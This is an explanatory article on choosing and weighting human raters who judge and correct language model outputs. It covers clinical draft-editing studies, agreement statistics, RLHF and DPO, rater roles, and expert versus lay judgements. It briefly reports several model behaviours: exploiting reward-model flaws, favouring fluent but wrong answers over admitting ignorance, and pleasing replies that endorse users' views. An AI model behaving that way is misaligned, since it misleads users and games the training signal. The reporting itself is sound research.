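# Choosing and weighting human raters to correct language model outputs

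## What raters do, and what is missing without an answer key

Companies that build language models, and the hospitals and firms that use them, employ people called raters to judge and correct what the models write. Researchers also call them annotators or labelers. A rater is often unnecessary for a sum or a piece of code, since a program can check the result. No such check exists for a reply to a patient, and two competent people may correct the same reply differently.

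In 2025, nine eye surgeons at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered common questions about cataract surgery, partly by correcting drafts from OpenAI's model GPT-4o (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, *Editing with AI*, 2025). One question was whether the surgeon puts a needle in the eye. The draft began, "No, a needle is not put into your eye during cataract surgery." One surgeon changed the opening to a yes and explained that some steps of the operation use needles in a standard way. Another had the system delete the first sentence and left the rest alone. Both removed the false sentence, and anyone could confirm that it was false in a textbook of eye surgery. But a patient reading the first correction would learn that there will be needles, while a patient reading the second would get no direct yes or no. There is no answer key (a set of right answers that anyone can check without relying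 on the raters' opinions) for choosing between the two corrections.

Differences of this kind are common. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) had a physician and two nurses each answer the same 40 patient messages, then treated each reply as a draft for one of the other two to edit. In response to a message about unexplained weakness, one clinician asked where the weakness was and whether the patient had checked her blood pressure at home, while another asked about fevers, weight loss and blood in bowel movements. On average, a colleague's reply would have saved 24% of the editing. The best commercial model in the study would have saved 26%, so by this measure it came about as close to a clinician's reply as another clinician did. The measure is strict because it compares content sentence by sentence. When the researchers compared only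 broad themes, such as sympathy or questions about symptoms, the clinicians' overlap score rose from 0.24 to 0.62.

### Four kinds of judgement

A rater may give a score, a comparison, a rubric judgement or a correction.

A score places one output on a scale. The surgeons in the cataract study also scored their colleagues' answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm. Scores are quick to give, but people use scales differently, so one rater's 70 out of 100 may be another's 85. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on adjusting for these differences, notes them among raters who score from 0 to 100.

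In a comparison, the rater says which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. This avoids the problem of scales and is much easier than writing an ideal answer, but it does not show why the rater preferred one output or whether that output was good. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's choices among model replies. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second reply, but the choice alone does not show whether the name or the advice decided it.

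In a rubric judgement, the rater reads an output and marks a written criterion as met or not met. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical replies, works this way. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, even though each judgement covered only one criterion.

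A correction is a rater's rewritten version of the output, in whole or in part. It takes the most effort and gives the most information, since it shows both what the rater objected to and what should replace it. Sharma and colleagues counted 27 changes to wrong or ambiguous content, 63 deletions of superfluous detail, 43 additions and 9 rewordings. Fewer than one change in five dealt with wrong or ambiguous content, and the rest concerned what a patient needs to read.

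Projects often combine these. For the dataset *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had raters score each reply on a five-point scale from "not" to "perfectly" helpful and explain the score in a few sentences. Other raters then rewrote replies using that feedback. The researchers had in mind tasks with no verifiable answer, such as writing a speech or proposing a research idea.

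The results have two uses. The first is to repair a single output before someone relies on it. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on work by Seegmiller and colleagues, describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote in about constant nausea. The draft reply suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced this by asking whether she could be pregnant. Most repairs are less dramatic. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians who sent 919 messages and started from the model's draft in 58% of them. In one exchange, the draft advised waiting three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added a few words of sympathy.

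How often drafts need editing depends on the setting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit them. The cataract surgeons, however, edited only 34 of the 144 drafts they could change directly. The difference is probably because the cataract questions were general, while a message in a clinic concerns one patient's record.

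The other use of a correction is to train the model. Repairing a draft doesn't change the model, so the next draft may contain the same mistake. Training changes the model's later drafts, for better or worse, so a rater's error can appear in replies that no rater sees.

### How comparisons train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies to prompts. Finally they have the language model write replies, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers now use RLHF alongside training on mathematics, code and other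 tasks where a program can verify the answer. Lambert sees RLHF's domain as style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Early projects collected different things: rankings of several replies, scores from 1 to 5 followed by a ranking, or a choice between two. Developers often reduce all of these to pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) observes, and so discard how much better the chosen one was. To get from pairs to scores they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

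P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

Suppose the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0, but a rater preferred A. The formula gives that choice a probability of 0.38. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible across all the comparisons together.

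The formula has no term for who made the choice. If ten raters judge one pair and eight prefer A, the difference in scores that fits best is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The result is the same whether all ten waver and would each pick A eight times in ten, or eight firmly prefer A and two firmly prefer B. In its standard use, the model assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes the assumed raters as "identical". The model in effect treats the raters as one person who is sometimes inconsistent, and that person may resemble none of them if they really differ.

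In the last step, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model may learn to give replies that earn a high reward because of flaws in the reward model but are no better for the reader.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but puts another quantity in the place of each score:

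β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β is a constant that controls how close training keeps the model to the starting model. Training widens the gap in this quantity between the chosen reply and the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run than the three-step method, but it is based on the same formula, so it also assumes a single imaginary rater.

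### Why an answer key may be missing

What a rater can contribute depends on why there is no answer key.

Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody can check it in time. A test would have shown whether the woman with nausea was pregnant, but her physician had to write back before anyone had done one. In such cases a rater's judgement is an estimate of a fact. People who know more should estimate better, and later events can prove an estimate wrong.

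In other cases, such as whether a reply breaks a community's standards of offensiveness, the answer depends on what that community thinks, and no expert can look it up elsewhere. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences. A rater can supply the second kind by being good at telling what other people in the community think, or just by belonging to a representative sample of it. If 60% of such a sample find a reply offensive and 40% do not, the finding is that the community is divided in roughly that proportion.

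Informed people also disagree on some questions, with nothing to settle the matter. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined clinical decisions that depend on values and measured physicians' disagreement by entropy, which for a choice between two options runs from 0 (all agree) to 1 (an even split). The median was 0.855, roughly equivalent to a 72 to 28 split. The clinicians who worked with Seegmiller and colleagues also disagreed about whether a reply should tell patients what to do if they get worse. Some thought the benefit did not outweigh the burden on the patient. More medical knowledge would not obviously end that dispute. Coyne argues that on hard, open-ended cases like these, a rater may be exercising authority more than giving evidence, which raises the question of who is entitled to that authority.

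A single reply can involve all three. It is a fact that surgeons use needles. Whether a blunt yes alarms patients in general is a question about patients. Good surgeons may never agree on how much a short reply ought to tell patients. A 55 to 45 split looks the same in the data whichever of these causes it.

### Measuring agreement

Lacking a key, people who run rating projects usually start by asking how far the raters agree. The plain percentage misleads when most outputs are good, because two raters who approve of nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

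kappa = (P_o - P_e) / (1 - P_e)

P_o is the share of outputs the two raters agree on, and P_e is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose they judge 100 outputs as follows.

| | Rater 2: good | Rater 2: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: good | 70 | 10 |
| Rater 1: bad | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 outputs, and each calls 80 of the 100 good. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "good" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "bad" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.80 - 0.68) / (1 - 0.68) = 0.375, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is so low because, as the table shows, the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 outputs that at least one of them called bad. If each rater had called half of the outputs good, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

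HealthBench looks much like this invented example. Its physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had two graders, and with two graders these rates imply a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 - D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For the hundred outputs above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa.

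For numerical scores, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. If differences between outputs contribute a variance of 0.3, differences in the raters' severity 0.1, and everything else 0.6, the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.3/1.0, or 0.30. The ICC for consistency leaves out severity and is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

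A low ICC does not always mean that raters disagree widely. If all the drafts are about equally good, there is little variance between them, and the ICC can fall near zero even though every rater gives every draft a 4 or a 5. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), in which clinicians scored drafted replies to cancer patients, likewise cautions that fairly low absolute agreement need not mean very different impressions of a reply. These statistics also do not suit every task. Coyne considers them suitable where raters should converge on an external standard, but not where raters represent the range of views in a population.

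High agreement does not show that the raters are right. Kappa, alpha and the ICC compare raters with one another, not with the truth, so a bias the raters share can only make them look better. Two physicians who overlook the same mistake in an AI-drafted reply, for example, agree perfectly about that draft. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports a simulated exercise in which primary care physicians reviewed such drafts, some with serious mistakes. Most physicians missed critical ones, and all but one "sent" at least one reply that contained an error.

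Raters can also agree because they are all correcting the same draft. One of the cataract surgeons read advice to wash the hair one week after the operation. He would have said two weeks, but he left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". If his colleagues did the same, the record would show unanimous support for one week, even if they would all have told a patient to wait two.

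## Deciding what the raters' judgement is for

Suppose a company hires a patient to rate replies, and she marks one as harmful that staff think is harmless. Whether they should overrule her depends on why they asked her. If they wanted someone to apply company policy to more replies than they could read themselves, she made a mistake. If they wanted to learn what patients find harmful, she may have told them something they didn't know. If the company had promised to let a panel of patients decide, it would have to count her vote even if staff still thought she was wrong.

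Coyne calls these three roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely say which role they have in mind, although it should determine whom they recruit, what they ask, and how they check and combine the ratings.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Raters who extend the designers' judgement try to answer as the designers would. The designers have no reason to hesitate before overruling such a rater, because their own opinion is the standard.

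Some raters supply evidence about facts or about a community's views. The designers can reject these raters' judgements, but they need a better reason than having expected different ones.

Authority gives the designers a reason to act even if the raters have not convinced them, much as a losing candidate has to accept an election result without having to agree with it. Coyne thinks raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". An obvious objection is that the company hires the raters, writes their questions and counts their votes. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies, some of which go on to supervise the government itself.

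The same sample of people can supply evidence for a decision or have authority over it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared the answers with its Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave, and adopted changes based on the disagreements. If OpenAI was free to choose which changes to adopt, the survey was evidence, and the respondents would have had authority only if the company had committed beforehand to following their answers.

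*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) had already separated prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief set out in guidelines, from descriptive annotation, which surveys the raters' own beliefs. These correspond roughly to extension and to evidence about a community. Neither covers authority, since a survey of beliefs doesn't determine whether anyone has to act on them.

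Coyne draws these consequences for the design of a project:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check | How to combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Designers' own labels; agreement among raters | Majority |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Majority is usually enough |
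| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither designers' labels nor agreement | Majority as a starting point |

The last column follows from what disagreement indicates in each role. Raters who disagree about company policy or a dose can't all be right, so a majority vote mostly discards errors. But raters who disagree about what offends them may all be reporting accurately, in which case a majority vote would discard accurate reports. When raters serve as an authority, the case for majority rule is that people commonly accept it as a way to settle disputes, particularly if they expect to win some other votes. A minority that always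 loses has less reason to accept it.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same object differently when asked about facts than when asked whether it breaks a rule based on those facts. Models meant to judge rule-breaking made notable errors when trained on factual labels. A project that asks raters whether a reply contains a swear word therefore can't treat their answers as verdicts on whether the reply is offensive.

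### Two early projects

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Candidates marked texts as sensitive or not and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Agreement below 75% on either task counted against a candidate, as did an average score below 6 out of 7 for written answers to sensitive prompts, but neither automatically excluded anyone. The researchers also wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences".

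Coyne classes this as extension, and the researchers' instructions to raters also support him. The researchers told raters to put helpfulness first while collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The raters reversed their priorities because the researchers asked them to, which makes sense only if it was up to the researchers to set them.

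Ouyang and colleagues also wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so the project was not pure extension. Because they could not legally hire by demographic criteria, they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. People who only copy the researchers' judgement don't need such knowledge, and Coyne takes the question as a sign of the evidence role. The two aims conflict here, because a candidate who recognised a slur the researchers had missed would have scored lower on agreement with them.

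OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers. The raters it selected agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that OpenAI hired without screening reached 77.3%. This doesn't show that the screening failed, because neither figure measures agreement with the researchers.

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach to training an assistant in the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They started with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied conversations with the model, guessing that these people would also judge its replies well.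 They banned a few workers for very poor data but did not filter anyone by agreement. When they later compared the raters' choices with their own on about 320 examples, they agreed only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

In an extension project, 63% agreement would be a serious problem. Coyne classes this project as evidence, because Anthropic chose raters for how well they thought and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". It is less clear what the raters' judgements were evidence of. Anthropic told the raters to reward only honest replies but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. A small group of prolific American workers also could not represent a community. Bai and colleagues write that they let the raters' common sense define helpful and harmless behaviour, which sounds more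 like authority, though without the representative sample that Coyne requires. They did not defend this as a permanent arrangement. They thought that researchers alone should not decide how deployed systems behave, and suggested that an independent organisation with legal and cultural expertise might collect preference data under rules that gave more people a say.

### How mixed roles fail

Coyne accepts that raters' judgement can sometimes serve more than one purpose. Extension and evidence go together when designers want their system to follow the community's view of what is harmful, because the best way to carry out their wishes is to recruit people who know that view. A jury combines evidence with authority, since people accept its verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because its members were chosen at random. Extension and authority can't be combined, because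 a panel that the company has selected for agreeing with it has no independent say.

The way a project screens its raters can undermine its purpose. Suppose a company wants to learn whether a community finds a word offensive, and 60% of the community do but the project's designers do not. The company screens candidates against the designers' labels, which lets through 90% of those who share the designers' view but only 30% of those who don't. Of every 100 candidates, 36 who accept the word and 18 who object to it become raters. Only a third of the raters object, so the company underestimates how much of the community finds the word offensive.

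Coyne thinks Anthropic's Slack channel was mildly self-defeating because discussing hard cases there diluted the raters' judgement with the researchers' own. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to keep pay fair and hear about problems. OpenAI did use its chat room to settle hard cases, which suited its project because the aim was to get the researchers' answers.

Fragmentation happens when instructions leave the raters' role unclear, so each rater chooses one. Coyne's example is OpenAI's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater may apply what she takes to be company policy, another his own opinion, and a third what she thinks most people would say. If they split two to one, the split doesn't measure anything in particular. The criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI's instructions also defined each word with examples. But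 for borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant themselves, which is a question about their own wishes.

Misattribution is a mismatch between what a company tells the public about its raters and what the raters do. For example, a company might announce that ordinary people decided how its assistant discusses abortion, even though its staff removed raters they disagreed with and changed some of the results. If the assistant then causes harm, the public seems partly to blame, although the company made the decisions. Coyne considers this failure particularly troubling because it can hide who is responsible.

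### When principles conflict

Even clear principles leave raters a good deal of freedom. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Raters may all want a reply to be accurate, refer the user to a doctor and avoid causing alarm. But a rater who cares most about accuracy may choose a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while one who cares most about avoiding alarm may choose a reply that advises rest.

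Buyl and colleagues measured how often this matters in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and a second safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of replies, they had GPT-4o judge which one better followed each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", or whether there was no clear difference. In about 15 to 20% of pairs, some principles favoured one reply and some favoured the other. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either.

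When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, which is unsurprising in data about harm. No principle won every time. Through their choices, the raters had in effect ranked the principles, which Anthropic had never done. More generally, *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats each comparison as an act of interpretation, in which the rater decides what the principles mean for the case and which of them takes priority.

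Anthropic's raters chose against the principles in 28.9% of the pairs where the principles agreed. In the PKU data the figure was 14.4% for overall preference and 20.0% when raters judged helpfulness alone. Calling such choices arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do, seems too strong, because Anthropic had asked its raters to use their own intuitions, not these 21 principles, and GPT-4o's reading of a principle may differ from a person's. When tested as a rater, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own earlier judgements. On the Anthropic data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against it in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%.

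How a company should treat the 28.9% depends on the raters' role. If it wanted them to apply the 21 principles on its behalf, these choices would be errors to correct. If it wanted evidence about harm, some of the choices might reveal a consideration missing from the list. A representative panel with authority would be entitled to make such choices, as long as its idea of harm was reasonable.

### One assistant, four groups of raters

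Coyne recommends dividing ratings by the quality being rated and choosing a role for the raters in each case. If an independent fact or a community's opinion determines the right answer, raters should supply evidence of it. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, the company has to choose between having raters apply its judgement (extension) and letting them decide (authority). Its interest in how its product responds and its wish to keep responsibility in one place are reasons for extension, while large effects on the public are a reason for authority. A company building a health assistant would need all three roles.

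No fact makes a warm tone better than a neutral one in a reply to a worried user, and Coyne thinks the company may choose whichever tone it prefers. It could hire people who apply its style guide well, test them on replies that its staff have already labelled, and overrule them when they depart from the guide. It could set the standard in a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a shared framework for training and evaluation. If the company wants a tone that patients like, it should ask patients.

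To check the dosage of a painkiller, the company needs pharmacists or physicians to judge whether the stated dose is correct. Staff opinion and patients' preferences are irrelevant. If five pharmacists are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right 94% of the time. That gain disappears if they all learned the same outdated dose. Raters chosen for good writing would be a poor substitute. In a test by Bai and colleagues, the model trained on their raters' choices strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know".

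Patients sometimes describe their bodies in crude words, and the company has to know whether the assistant may repeat them. That depends on what the assistant's users find offensive, so a representative sample of them can answer, and the company should not remove anyone for giving an unusual answer. If 30% object, the company should use that percentage in training, because a majority vote would record no objections.

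Some users will ask whether the law should allow assisted dying. The assistant could take a side, set out the arguments or decline, and Coyne would let a randomly drawn panel choose, with the company having agreed to follow its decision. *Position*, a 2026 paper, objects to relying on such votes because majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, so a fair procedure does not guarantee a good result. It adds that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever people the budget happened to cover. Coyne's demand for a random sample answers the objection about budgets. He answers the objection about majorities less fully, because although he says a panel's discretion can be limited, someone has to set the limits.

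The difficulty is greatest where a question is both political and factual. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but would let the public decide whether the model should give it. For a health assistant, the equivalent might be whether a vaccine is safe. A panel could vote that the assistant should not answer, and a patient would then go without information that a physician would have given. Before the company recruits anyone, it has to decide whether to treat vaccine safety as a factual question, like dosage, or a political one, like assisted dying, and that decision will largely determine the outcome.

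### The cost of separate raters, and who ranks the results

Four groups of raters cost more than one. Coyne concedes that separate training pipelines need more computing power and that at some point the expense will outweigh the benefit. But he notes that some developers already separate qualities to a limited extent, as Anthropic did with helpfulness and harmlessness, and he cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings. These points address the cost of computing better than the cost of raters. Pharmacists and representative panels are expensive, and Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons to save money. A company can limit the cost by sending the pharmacists only replies that mention a dose.

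Someone must also decide which quality takes priority when the ratings conflict, for example when the company's preferred tone makes a warning about an overdose sound mild. Coyne points out that any system with a single reward already contains such a ranking, whether or not anyone chose it. Anthropic's main dataset held about 96,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, all weighted equally, so helpfulness counted for more than twice as much because it had more comparisons. The two qualities did conflict, since models trained to judge one did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues tried multiplying the weight of the harmlessness comparisons, and multipliers of 2 or 3 improved average accuracy on the two qualities. But that average counted both qualities equally, which was also a choice about their importance.

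Coyne also replies that his three roles apply to the question of ranking. The company might decide it alone, ask experts which errors do most harm, or put it to a panel. This is reasonable, but the company must still first choose who will do the ranking, and on Coyne's own account a panel has authority only if the company consents.

OpenAI decided for its raters how to rank helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and put the ranking in writing. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, it told raters to prefer the more truthful and harmless output in most cases. They could choose the other output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice. Under that rule, raters of a health assistant could almost never choose a more helpful output over a more truthful and harmless one.

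## Domain experts or lay raters: what direct comparisons show

Domain experts cost more than lay raters, so a company needs to know whether the two groups would judge its outputs differently. Researchers have tested this directly by having both groups judge the same outputs in fiction, emotional support and translation. The groups often disagree, but it is harder to tell whether the lay raters have missed something or just have different preferences.

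### Fiction

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a style description and a content outline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and the researchers paired each of the 150 human excerpts with one by a model. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 of these authors, which gave them another 90 pairs.

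The 28 writers then judged the pairs, except those containing their own work, as did 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Nobody knew which excerpt came from a model. Readers chose the excerpt that was better written or, when shown a passage by the real author, the one that better captured that author's style. Three MFA writers and about 20 general readers answered each question about each pair, giving 10,920 judgements in total. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

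They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI text 70% of the time, its odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and the odds of the human text are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of 5.4. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers favoured the human text.

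These ratios make preferences look stronger than they are, because in a choice between two texts the ratio is the square of the plain odds. The percentage is r / (1 + r), where r is the square root of the ratio. For the MFA readers' ratio of 0.13, r is 0.36, so the AI text won about 27% of the time. These readers chose the human text a little under three times as often as the AI text, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe ratios of this size as six- to eight-fold preferences for the human excerpts.

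The table gives percentages alongside the ratios. Kappa here is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and measures agreement within each group.

| | MFA readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio | AI chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
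| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

General readers slightly preferred the prompted models' writing to that of trained writers, but MFA readers preferred the trained writers' work. After the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI text, general readers by a wider margin.

The general readers barely agreed with one another, but they weren't choosing at random. Their odds ratio was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.15), while random choices would give a ratio near 1. Their tastes probably varied widely, with a slight shared preference for the AI text. Careless reading would also lower kappa, although every reader had to justify each choice in two or three sentences.

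The MFA readers seem to have objected to particular habits in the models' writing. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, high Pangram scores made MFA readers much less likely to choose an excerpt, but did not make general readers less likely to. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of the MFA readers' aversion. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable effect. A developer who wanted to remove such habits would have learned about them only from the MFA readers' choices.

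The experiment is limited because the writers were imitating other people for $75 an excerpt and the models date from 2024. The fine-tuned comparison also covered fewer authors and only one model, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the reversal. A company could misread the finding that the fine-tuned model won more than half of the quality judgements for 28 of the 30 authors. That count gives each expert and lay vote equal weight, and general readers cast 21 of every 24 votes, so it mostly reflects lay opinion.

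In a follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the reasons that 28 expert and 131 lay judges gave for their preferences. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often called a text "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the passage. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and AI writing in 62% after the models were fine-tuned. These percentages match 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90, which suggests that they are majority votes on the same pairs as in the earlier study, so they probably don't independently confirm its results.

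Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar difference without asking anyone for reasons. They took five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and they grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions. The grouping did not use information about who was an expert, but it produced one group of mostly lay readers and another of mostly critics and professional writers. Sentence length and complexity, varied vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more for the lay group, while the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in emotional tone mattered more for the experts. Experts favoured stories that were less uniformly positive and whose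 neighbouring sentences were less closely linked.

Marco and colleagues also report that business students preferred AI stories 57.6% of the time in one dataset, while literary experts preferred them 2.2% of the time in another. Differences between the stories could explain most of that gap. The students compared a small model with average writers, while the experts compared older models such as GPT-3.5 with stories from *The New Yorker*. The same problem affects the two groups of readers, because a feature can influence a reader's preference only if the stories she read differ in it. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this by giving both of their groups the same excerpts.

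### Emotional support

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts, a larger group of crowd workers (lay raters who do small tasks online) and three language models answered 21 questions about the helper's replies, such as whether they validated the other person's emotions.

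The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The median was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. On 18 of the 21 questions, the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts, a shared bias that averaging more crowd ratings would not remove. Kumar and colleagues found that even the crowd's average agreed with the experts less well than the experts agreed with one another. The crowd workers for one of the four sets of conversations had received an hour's training, but they did not reach the experts' level either.

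One helper replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissed the other person's emotions because it treated a personal problem as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others marked the reply as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating was that a reply was dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts disagreed in this way.

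For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. Crowd workers agreed with these support-seekers at a median kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. These experts were therefore the worse choice for predicting whether people will say they felt understood. The researchers suggest that support-seekers and crowd workers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings agree without requiring a shared understanding of empathy. Even if so, the experts would still be worse at predicting what people report.

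Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked for behaviour that can please readers but leave them worse off. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers distinguished soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user about what an event means or who is to blame). Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role also increased endorsing and reduced reframing, while the therapist role did the opposite.

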